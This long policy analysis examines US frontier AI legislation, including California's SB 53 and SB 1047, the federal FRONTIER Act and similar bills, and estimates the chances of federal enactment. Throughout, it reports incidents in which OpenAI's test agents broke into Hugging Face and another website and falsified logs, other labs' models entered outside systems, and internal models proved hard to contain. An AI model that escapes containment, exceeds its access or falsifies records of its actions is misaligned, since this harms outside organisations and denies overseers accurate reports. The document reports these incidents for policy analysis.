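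No US law required any of this. The decision supports the case for voluntary restraint, but it also shows how much depended on one company. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, other developers could have been expected to reach the same level by about November 2026, and SB 53 doesn't require them to take the same precaution.

On 24 November, Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies reportedly had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping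 a model internal doesn't make it safe, and the July hack supports this.

Outsiders can't check these accounts, which is a large part of the problem. State officials may learn a little more from the summaries of internal risk that SB 53 requires, but developers assess the risk themselves, and the law gives officials no power to act on the results.

### Why didn't SB 53 require a report?

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. His office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

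That is a fair description of most of the law, since SB 53 generally requires a death, an injury or another actual catastrophe before a developer has to report anything. The legislature narrowed the bill after the technology industry lobbied it. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) blames that lobbying for weakening the bill.

The clause on deceptive models is a closer call, because the deception need only materially increase the risk of catastrophe and happen outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents falsified logs during a test of their hacking skill, not their honesty. So OpenAI arguably had to report the hack, unless the model fell below the compute threshold or the increase in risk was too small. The developer is the first to judge the size of that increase, and has an obvious incentive to call it small.

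OpenAI now thinks SB 53 is too narrow. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company asked the state on 21 August to extend the law to models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor those models for behavior that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face hack and would cover little else. The change would still be a real improvement, and it comes from a company that had opposed SB 1047 and lobbied against SB 53.

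Newsom's office told critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the legislature can update it only by passing another bill.

### Would SB 1047 have made a difference?

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the hack, and the bill's text mostly supports him. It would have required a developer to report an incident within 72 hours if a model acted on its own, or the developer's controls failed critically, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, whether or not anyone had been hurt. OpenAI could have disputed whether the risk had risen, or whether its research model was large and expensive enough to be covered, but its position would have been much weaker than under SB 53.

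How much sooner the state would have known depends on when those 72 hours began. They would have started when OpenAI learned of an incident, or knew enough to reasonably believe there had been one. If the behavior in May was serious enough to count as an incident, California could have heard about it weeks before the attack. If the 72 hours started only on the day OpenAI linked the breach to its own tests, the report would have arrived around the time of the company's public announcement.

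It is much more doubtful that SB 1047 would have prevented the incident. The bill would have barred developers from using a dangerous model for anything beyond training and testing, but OpenAI was testing this one. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down, which doesn't help a company that hasn't noticed anything wrong. Its security rules dealt mainly with stopping people from stealing or misusing a model, and dealt less with stopping a model from getting out.

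Outside audits would have had the best chance. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have allowed work on mandatory audits to begin and required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control. An auditor who looked at OpenAI's test environment in the spring of 2026 might have found the weakness. But the first yearly audit could just as easily have happened in the autumn, and the state's binding rules for auditors weren't due until 2027.

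A former OpenAI employee estimated that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. That estimate is about right for the shutdown requirement, which California still doesn't have. Incident reporting was delayed by only a year, and losing SB 1047's broader definition of an incident mattered more than the delay.

The federal bills could not have helped in time. The House bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown dates from July 2026, the month of the attack. Even with that power, officials can't stop an attack they don't know about. A containment rule would have been more relevant, but the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, apparently lacked one. After the hack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, pushed to add containment language to it (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

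The table applies the same questions to each event. For the federal proposals, it assumes that they had already been law.

| Event | Would SB 1047 have prevented it? | Would SB 1047 have revealed it sooner? | Would the federal proposals have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | Probably not | Probably, by anything from a day or two to several weeks | A containment rule might have; a shutdown power wouldn't |
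| OpenAI's agents take over a German website | Probably not | Possibly, if it raised the risk of critical harm | As above |
| Claude models enter outside systems | Probably not; the cause was a faulty test setup | Possibly, for the same reason | A containment rule might have caught the faulty setup |
| Meta's and Google's models enter outside systems | Probably not | Possibly | A containment rule might have |
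| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | No difference; Anthropic held it back anyway | No difference | No difference |
| Staff say internal models are unsafe | It might have limited some internal use | Partly, through audits | A shutdown power might have, in an emergency |

The answers are mostly "possibly" because the bills dealt with testing accidents only in passing. In 2024, legislators were mainly worried about what people might do with a released model. This gap supports waiting for better evidence, since a bill written today would cover testing properly. It also supports passing a reporting law early, because a broad one would have produced some of that evidence.

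### What did companies agree with the White House?

On 29 September 2026, two years to the day after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page voluntary accord. News reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's preferred term for AI, or the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

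Mascellino describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
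3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. On paper, the accord goes further than SB 53 because it calls for an outside audit, which California has never required, and deals directly with models that break into other systems. But the auditors report to the company's own board, whereas SB 1047 would have made developers publish a version of the audit report.

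The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", and no one has announced any way of enforcing it, Duball notes. He suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the arrangement and said he would name someone to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals have a motive to report each other's failures, but an equally good one to keep quiet if each has similar failures to hide, as at least four of the six did.

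A company that signed the accord and ignored it might still face a lawsuit for deception, because consumer protection law generally forbids companies to mislead the public.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the joint commitment "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but saw open questions. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, objected to putting so much faith in self-policing. Rugaber and colleagues point out that companies were already doing some of what they promised, or had promised it before.

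OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord was signed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing its progress sometimes meant not training a model at all. Because this came before the accord, it is evidence that companies will sometimes hold back on their own, not that the accord made them do so.

The text allows for later legislation, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a start. For now, though, opponents of a federal bill can cite it against the bill, much as they could cite voluntary frameworks in 2024.

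### Did anyone need a law to find out?

People who favor waiting can also draw a reasonable argument from the events of 2026. The public learned about the Hugging Face hack in detail, although no federal law required disclosure and California's officials thought their state's law didn't either. Hugging Face published a 23-page account (Fortune, 2026), and on 26 August OpenAI and two independent research organizations published their own reports (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A mandatory report might have told the public less, because California's SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records.

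Existing law was also in use. On 3 August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also faces a class action. On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which long predates frontier AI. He is seeking civil penalties and a court order to change how OpenAI operates, according to Lecher's *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026).

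Nor has anyone shown that a frontier AI law has stopped an incident. SB 53 and the EU's rules for general-purpose models were both in force in July 2026, and the attack happened anyway. (A prevented incident would be hard to detect, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. It's still fair to ask supporters for an example.)

The argument is strongest on prevention, but it gives the companies too much credit on disclosure. OpenAI came forward only after its victim had caught the intruder and made the intrusion public. The victim did not do the same in the case of the German website, and the public learned about it months later from Reuters. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has failed to give detailed information about dozens of other incidents.

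OpenAI also limited what outsiders could examine. METR and Redwood Research, the two organizations that investigated the agents' behavior, could look at only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of its security failures or how well it had responded. Their work covers what the agents did, but not what managers knew or when. Members of Congress asked for key records and mostly didn't get them.

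Bonta's lawsuit may force OpenAI to hand over some of those records. But he filed it four months after the attack, and a court case can take years. If similar agents are already running elsewhere, a government needs the information within days.

In *Trust but Verify*, the latest major review of SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion. They call the law a critical first step that should produce evidence for later policy, but say California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Cuéllar, a co-author who helped lead Newsom's expert group, has since joined Anthropic.

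SB 53's failure to require a report in July is a poor argument against reporting laws in general. In 2024 the legislature passed a broader definition of an incident, which would probably have covered the hack, but later gave it up to get a bill signed.

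## What are the odds for the federal bills that lapse in January 2027?

A broad definition of a safety incident, much like the one California gave up, appeared in Congress in July 2026. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the theft of a frontier model's weights would count as a critical safety incident, and so would a developer's loss of control of the model, even if nobody got hurt. The bill had not reached a floor vote by early December, and it will lapse on 3 January 2027.

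Someone will almost certainly reintroduce a version of the lapsed legislation, but a frontier AI bill probably has only a little over a one-in-five chance of becoming federal law before the next Congress ends in January 2029. It would need Republican votes in the Senate and the president's consent, and its supporters still disagree about what to do with state laws.

### The main bills of 2025–26

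| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senators Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) | Make developers submit powerful models for government testing before release | Introduced in 2025; no floor vote |
| Great American AI Act | Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Set frontier AI duties and displace state laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
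| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan and four others | Require safety frameworks, audits and incident reports; allow emergency orders | Introduced in July 2026; no floor vote |
| House "kill switch" bill | Representatives Ted Lieu (D) and Nathaniel Moran (R) | Require a shutdown mechanism and let the Department of Homeland Security order its use | No floor vote |
| Senate "kill switch" bill | Senator John Kennedy (R) | Require a shutdown mechanism that the company controls | Not enacted |
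| Thune–Klobuchar bill | Senators John Thune (R) and Amy Klobuchar (D), with Ted Cruz (R) | Unpublished as of mid-September | Talks stalled in September 2026 |

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of these. It uses SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations and sorts developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A "large" company, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. For a "very large" company, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, an organization licensed by the Commerce Department would also assess whether its precautions were good enough.

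The federal bill's spending test covers some companies that SB 53's revenue test does not. A start-up that had earned $100 million over three years and spent $2 billion on AI would have the heavier duties under the federal bill but not in California.

The commerce secretary could also order a developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one it used only internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and be renewable. Developers that broke an order would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

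The bill would let officials raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, which looks like a mistake. Most of Anthropic's frontier models are apparently under the threshold already, so officials are more likely to need to lower it than to raise it.

Another weakness is the bill's test of acceptable risk, which a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objected that developers would make this judgment themselves, despite their strong incentive to release the model.

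Hawley and Blumenthal's bill is narrower, but its testing requirement is stricter. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Energy Department would run the testing program, and any developer above a compute threshold would have to take part before putting a model on the market. Hawley argued in September 2026 that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that Congress should make sure it continued.

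The two kill switch bills differ in who would control the switch, but neither would help against an attack like the one on Hugging Face unless somebody noticed it in time.

Senate Democrats also had a bill to create an AI safety board, which Cruz blocked.

Anthropic was circulating its own bill in Congress when Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026. The draft would not have required evaluators to have a license, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer a version that regulators would find hard to use. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported that Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would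 rewrite it.

### Why did none of them reach a vote in the autumn?

In September 2026, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just gone public with fears that the companies' products could threaten human existence. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry must slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*). Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, said he had never seen an industry ask for regulation before.

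President Trump answered two days later by calling the danger a "hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies "can self-police" and should slow down if they wanted to, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

Johnson used the companies' warnings to argue against a law. The companies wanted one because a company that slows down alone may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and his reply didn't address that. It was still politically effective, and two weeks later the companies helped him by signing a voluntary accord at the White House.

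The bills also had little time, because the House was about to leave for a six-week recess lasting until after the election. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reports that some Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards. He had already signaled that the House would not act on AI before leaving.

The Senate Republican whip, John Barrasso, saw no proposal close to a vote and pointed to other priorities. Senator Rick Scott listed unfinished work, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

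Kennedy planned to ask for unanimous consent on 16 September, a procedure that passes a bill at once unless a senator objects. He told Everett and Gold that he didn't know whether anyone would object (*Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, 2026).

Even without Trump and the recess, Congress had no single bill to vote on. Hawley and Blumenthal wanted a vote on theirs, Obernolte and Trahan were promoting the FRONTIER Act, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Obernolte and Trahan also had little control over the agenda because neither held a leadership position on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, as IAPP's *A View from DC* pointed out in its account of their June draft.

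Thune, as majority leader, could have brought his own bill to the floor. It was already a revived bill, building on one that he and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. But Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, and Klobuchar could not agree on a text. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that their talks were at a standstill by 29 September. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

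Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, gave the most general explanation, that Congress does nothing "until we have a holy heck moment". The Hugging Face hack was evidently not such a moment. Nobody had died, and by September the companies had described the hack in some detail and promised to improve.

### The fight over state laws

Preemption has complicated nearly every attempt at a federal AI law since 2025. Many Republicans and most large developers want one set of national rules. Most Democrats and safety groups don't want to give up state laws for weaker federal ones.

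In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill, by 215 votes to 214, that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace them. According to a critique on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, the bill's definition of an AI system covered nearly everything a modern computer can do, from facial recognition to financial risk models.

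Senate Republicans tied the ban to federal broadband money so that it would fit the rules for budget bills. A late attempt to shorten it to five years failed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

That vote makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it is. Cruz championed the ban but voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed. The 99 senators agreed that this particular ban was finished, but many of them would vote for a different one.

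Republican leaders tried again that autumn to block state AI laws through the annual defense bill. They dropped the idea in December after state lawmakers, parents' groups, unions and others objected. Thune called it "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order alone can't cancel a state law, so the administration has to win in court or get Congress to pass a statute. Six days after the order, Senator Ed Markey introduced the States' Right to Regulate AI Act with ten cosponsors, none of them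 Republican. The Senate sent it to Cruz's committee, and Quiver Quantitative's *S. 3557* lists no action after that.

Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support preemption as part of a larger deal. According to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research institute, he eventually persuaded Trahan, who wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft at least offered federal duties in return for preemption. The preemption would have lasted three years and covered state laws on developing AI models, but not laws on using them.

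According to a partial list from Trahan's office, the draft would have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would have been "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft itself did not distinguish federalizing a law from preempting it.

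ARI president Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake", and ARI ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. House Democrats' AI commission said the draft did "not meet the enormity" of the problem, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, narrowed the preemption. It would have barred states only from putting new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier models. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, praised this change and the bill's stronger audits in a statement on Capitol Releases.

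The sponsors seem to have lengthened the preemption's term in exchange for narrowing its scope. In September, Roll Call still described the preemption as lasting three years, but that was the period in the June draft. ARI analyzed the FRONTIER Act and found no end date.

ARI also pointed out that the preemption would have started immediately, while the federal system of licensed assessors would have taken years to build. The bill gave officials 180 days to write the main rules and the largest developers at least a year before their frameworks and first audits were due. If California had discovered a new danger in the meantime, it could not have added a duty to address it.

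Trahan has since changed sides on the question. Her revised FRONTIER Act, published in November 2026, leaves stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that two newer proposals do the same, and calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

Dropping preemption has so far lost the bill its lead Republican, Obernolte, who isn't formally a sponsor of the revised version, though Trahan says the two are still talking. Preemption was the main thing that Republicans and the industry stood to gain from a federal law, but including it had lost the bill the support of Democrats and safety groups.

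As a compromise, Congress could displace state laws only on subjects where a federal duty is already in force and at least as strict. New York's law already does something similar for incident reports. Such a rule would answer ARI's complaint about timing and save companies some duplicate paperwork, but it wouldn't satisfy anyone who wants preemption mainly to get rid of strict state laws.

### What changes in January?

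Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, so their committee chairs will decide which bills get a hearing and their leaders will decide which reach the floor. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, has already pointed to Trahan's work as an example of what his party is doing on AI.

Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, is next in line, and she wants strong federal standards and independent testing. Her objections helped stop the 2022 privacy bill. A chair with high standards could get a better bill out of committee, or delay one until it no longer has the votes to pass.

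Members of Congress can start from three new texts. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (D) | Senator Adam Schiff (D) | Representatives Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators placed inside companies |
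| Control over release | Government can block dangerous models | Every advanced model needs approval first | Models must meet government standards; commerce secretary can block release |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of these bills. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders, which fits the Hugging Face case well. It is also the first of the bills to directly address the speed of AI development. Under the bill, CAISI, the government's AI testing center, could limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities or the resources they put into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight of AI development, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

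These powers are the hardest to get through Congress. They are substantive rules rather than disclosure duties, so opponents can make a better case for waiting, especially while developers still disagree about how to measure capabilities.

The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other duties would begin 18 months after enactment. If Trump signed the bill on 1 July 2027, they would begin on 1 January 2029, less than three weeks before his term ends. Even if Congress passed the bill quickly, most of the work would therefore fall to the next administration.

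Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Lieu has privately suggested that Democratic leaders create a bipartisan select committee on AI. AI bills now fall to several committees, and a single panel could build expertise and agree on one text. But committee chairs rarely give up jurisdiction. When Speaker Nancy Pelosi set up a select committee on climate change in 2007, John Dingell, the chair of Energy and Commerce, objected. The new committee could not send bills to the floor, and the 2009 climate bill went through Energy and Commerce. A select committee on AI with the same limits could hold useful hearings, but it could also give leaders an excuse to wait for its report.

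Committees will also have other business. In the first week of December, both chambers held angry hearings on allegations that Nvidia's chips had reached China, and Hashim and colleagues expect many more once Democrats take over. The scandal keeps AI in the news, but it concerns exports rather than model safety, and members who have spent months questioning Nvidia may feel they have dealt with AI.

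Public opinion is less of an obstacle. In a Quinnipiac poll reported in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91% of Americans said the country should set safety guardrails for AI, and 74% said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies. But "guardrails" is vague enough that a voter can want them without caring whether Congress requires audits, and a member who opposes every bill in the table can still claim to support them.

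### How many Republican votes would a bill need?

With 50 senators each, Republicans would keep control through Vice President JD Vance's tie-breaking vote. Democratic control therefore means at least 51 senators, counting independents who side with the party. In the House it means at least 218 of 435 members. If every member votes and no Democrat defects, the most Republican votes a bill could need are:

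- to pass the House: none
- to end debate in the Senate: 60 − 51 = 9
- to override a veto in the Senate: 67 − 51 = 16
- to override a veto in the House: 290 − 218 = 72

Each extra Democratic seat lowers the last three figures by one, and each Democrat who votes no raises them by one. A bill can lose votes both from Democrats who think it is too weak and from those who worry it will drive AI companies away.

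Winning over nine Republican senators would be difficult but not unrealistic. Hawley has been asking for a vote on mandatory testing, and Kennedy wants at least a kill switch. Thom Tillis, who thought Congress could turn some industry-led rules into law, is retiring. The rest would probably want preemption of state laws, protection for smaller companies, or a White House signal that voting yes was safe.

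Congress does not appear to have the votes to override a Trump veto. Only five House Republicans sponsored or cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, the House kill switch bill or the SAFE AI Act, and an override could require 72. Any bill that becomes law in this period will almost certainly need Trump's acceptance.

He may be more willing than his posts in September suggested. He signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, and the accord with the companies at the end of September. By early December, his "SI Force" had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's licensing scheme as a formal version of what the administration already does.

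He may still not want a statute, because his present arrangements leave the decisions with him and a law would limit his discretion as well as the companies'. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, for example, would have let federal officials restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the commerce secretary's emergency orders. Companies that dislike unpredictable orders from the White House might welcome such a clause, but a president might veto a bill because of it.

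Solender notes that cooperation between the parties tends to revive after a crisis. His examples are the laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and gun safety that Congress passed in 2021 and 2022, after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. The president wanted to sign all three, so they show only that major bills can pass a Senate with a 60-vote rule when the president supports them.

It is nearly too late to pass the bills that lapse in January, even if Congress supports them. A bill that the president ignores normally becomes law after ten days, not counting Sundays. If Congress has adjourned for good by then, the bill fails and Congress cannot override him. Any bill that reaches Trump after about 22 December would therefore fail if he did not sign it.

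### Could Congress put it in a must-pass bill?

A president who would veto a separate AI bill might accept the same text inside a defense bill. Trump vetoed the defense bill in December 2020, partly because it failed to repeal a law that protects internet platforms from lawsuits, but Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. It was the only override of his first term, and most Republicans felt they had to pass the bill.

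The defense bill has already carried AI provisions. The version Congress enacted in December 2025, after leaders dropped preemption from it, requires intelligence agencies to track and evaluate their AI's performance, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. This rule was very limited and applied to the government's own systems. Rules for private developers attract much more lobbying.

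Hawley and Blumenthal's testing program is the kind of frontier AI proposal that would fit well into a defense bill, because the Energy Department would run it and the defense bill already covers that department's nuclear weapons laboratories. A duty to report stolen model weights or a loss of control would also be fairly easy to present as a national security measure. Licensing every advanced model and making developers liable for damage would be much harder to include, because other committees would claim jurisdiction over them and object.

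Obernolte and Trahan tried a version of this tactic in their June draft. It would have extended the law on sharing information about cyber threats through fiscal 2035, which gave members who cared about cybersecurity a reason to support the rest. But that law's long-term renewal had stalled for other reasons, so including it added another dispute to the draft.

Preemption can also pass as part of a larger bill. Its supporters have already tried to attach it to a budget bill and a defense bill, and they will have another chance whenever Democrats need Republican votes for a package. Members rushing to finish a long bill might accept a modest testing program in return for a broad ban on state laws, with little public debate. Democratic control of both chambers makes this less likely, because Democrats will write the first drafts.

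### What have others predicted?

No public prediction market appears to have a price for the passage of any of these bills. The dated forecasts that exist are expressed in words rather than as probabilities, and most are about the Congress that is about to end.

In June 2026, ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the Obernolte–Trahan draft "unlikely to pass out of committee or the House". On 16 September, Everett and Gold quoted Kennedy saying that an AI bill "would be impossible", adding "certainly, before the midterms; likely, during the lame duck". Both predictions have held up so far, although neither was very risky while Johnson controlled the House floor.

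In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, a more recent forecast published on 7 December, Smith (2026) expects the different state laws to remain but thinks the midterms "could bring a federal standard". That wording is compatible with almost any probability.

Smith also links the Democratic victory to a $2.5 trillion fall in technology shares in the days after the vote. This is the closest thing to a market forecast, but it's a poor guide to any one bill's chances. Investors could have been worrying about data centers, taxes or export controls, and share prices can fall when a law becomes slightly more likely, even if it remains unlikely.

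### Separate estimates for each stage

These estimates are judgments. A bill counts here only if it puts at least one binding safety duty on frontier developers, such as testing, auditing or reporting incidents. It can pass on its own or as part of another measure. A law that only ordered a study would not count.

| Outcome | Estimate | What would raise it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
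| Enactment before 3 January 2027 | About 1% | A last-minute addition to a bill that Congress has to pass | Nothing much; it is already close to zero |
| Reintroduction in 2027–28 | About 98% | Early agreement among sponsors on one text | Very little |
| Passage by at least one chamber in 2027–28 | About 65% | House leaders making it an early priority | A long dispute over committees, or a Democratic split over how strict to be |
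| Enactment in 2027–28 | About 23% | Support from Trump, a deal on state laws, or a serious accident | A veto threat, a weak voluntary scheme that looks successful, or a recession |
| Enactment of a law that lets officials block a model's release | About 10% | Evidence that a company ignored a clear danger | Courts or the White House stopping a dangerous model without a new law |

Reintroduction is close to certain because it takes only one member. Schiff and Hawley won six-year terms in 2024, and Blumenthal won his in 2022, so all three will still be in the Senate. Even if they lost interest, dozens of other members now want to sponsor an AI bill.

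The House is the chamber most likely to pass the bill, because Democrats can act there without Republican votes. The figure isn't higher because a majority party usually has more priorities than floor time, and because members from competitive districts are less keen to vote on a bill that can't become law. Leaders may also hold the bill back while they look for a version that can pass the Senate.

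The estimate for enactment comes from three steps:

chance of enactment = 0.65 × 0.5 × 0.7 ≈ 0.23

The 0.65 is the chance that one chamber passes a bill, the 0.5 is the chance that the other chamber then agrees, and the 0.7 is the chance that the bill becomes law once both have passed it. The 0.7 would be far too high for a bill that Trump opposed, but a bill with the support of nine Republican senators would usually be one that the White House had helped write or that congressional leaders had included in legislation he needed to sign.

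This result is in the upper half of the 10% to 30% range that the historical record suggests for a prominent bill in a single Congress. AI bills have more public support and attention than most bills, and from January they will have friendlier committee chairs. But the president has called the danger they address a hoax, an obstacle that most bills in the historical averages did not face.

The middle figure, the chance of agreement in the second chamber (most likely the Senate), is the least certain. If it is 30% instead of 50%, the chance of enactment falls to about 14%. If it is 70%, the chance of enactment rises to about 32%. The best early evidence will be whether Obernolte, or any Republican senator besides Hawley, sponsors a bill that leaves stronger state laws in force.

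## How much better must the later law be?

A low chance of passing later, such as the 23% estimated for Congress, counts against delaying a bill, but a good enough later law could still justify the delay. Since the 1970s, economists have studied the choice between acting now and waiting, mostly for decisions about land, factories and pollution.

### What is waiting worth?

Suppose a government can flood a valley for a dam now or decide next year. If it builds now and then learns that people valued the valley more than the electricity, it can't get the valley back, but if it waits and learns the opposite, it can still build. Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that this kind of uncertainty is a reason to restrict the irreversible activity.

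Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses it in a form that amounts to:

option value = E[max(build, preserve)] − max(E[build], E[preserve])

E means the average over all possible outcomes. The first term is the average result if the government learns the facts and then picks the better use. The second is the average result if it has to pick now. The first is never smaller, but it is larger only if the government will learn something that could change its decision and will still be free to act on it. Fisher also showed that this is equivalent to the option value that Dixit and Pindyck found in business decisions in *Investment under Uncertainty*.

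*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and will make one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, but next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At a 10% interest rate, building today is worth $300. Waiting a year, then building only if the price has risen, is worth $386, so the firm should wait even though building today would be profitable.

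The firm should instead build today if the factory costs less than $642, because a lost year of sales would then cost more than the information is worth. It should also build today if it will never get another chance.

*The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2001) treats a law as a similar investment because a legislature can't recover the cost of making a law that turns out badly. According to Fagan and Khan in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, this model favors delay when lawmaking costs are sunk, uncertainty is shrinking, the law's value is growing, and its short-term benefits are small.

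These models can justify long waits. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) found that, under reasonable assumptions, a firm should wait until a project's benefits are twice its costs. But that firm can invest later whenever it likes. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), citing earlier work, points out that a delayed decision counts as a real option only if there is a credible right to act later. A legislator has no such right, because the votes to pass the bill may be gone later.

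### Both choices can be hard to undo

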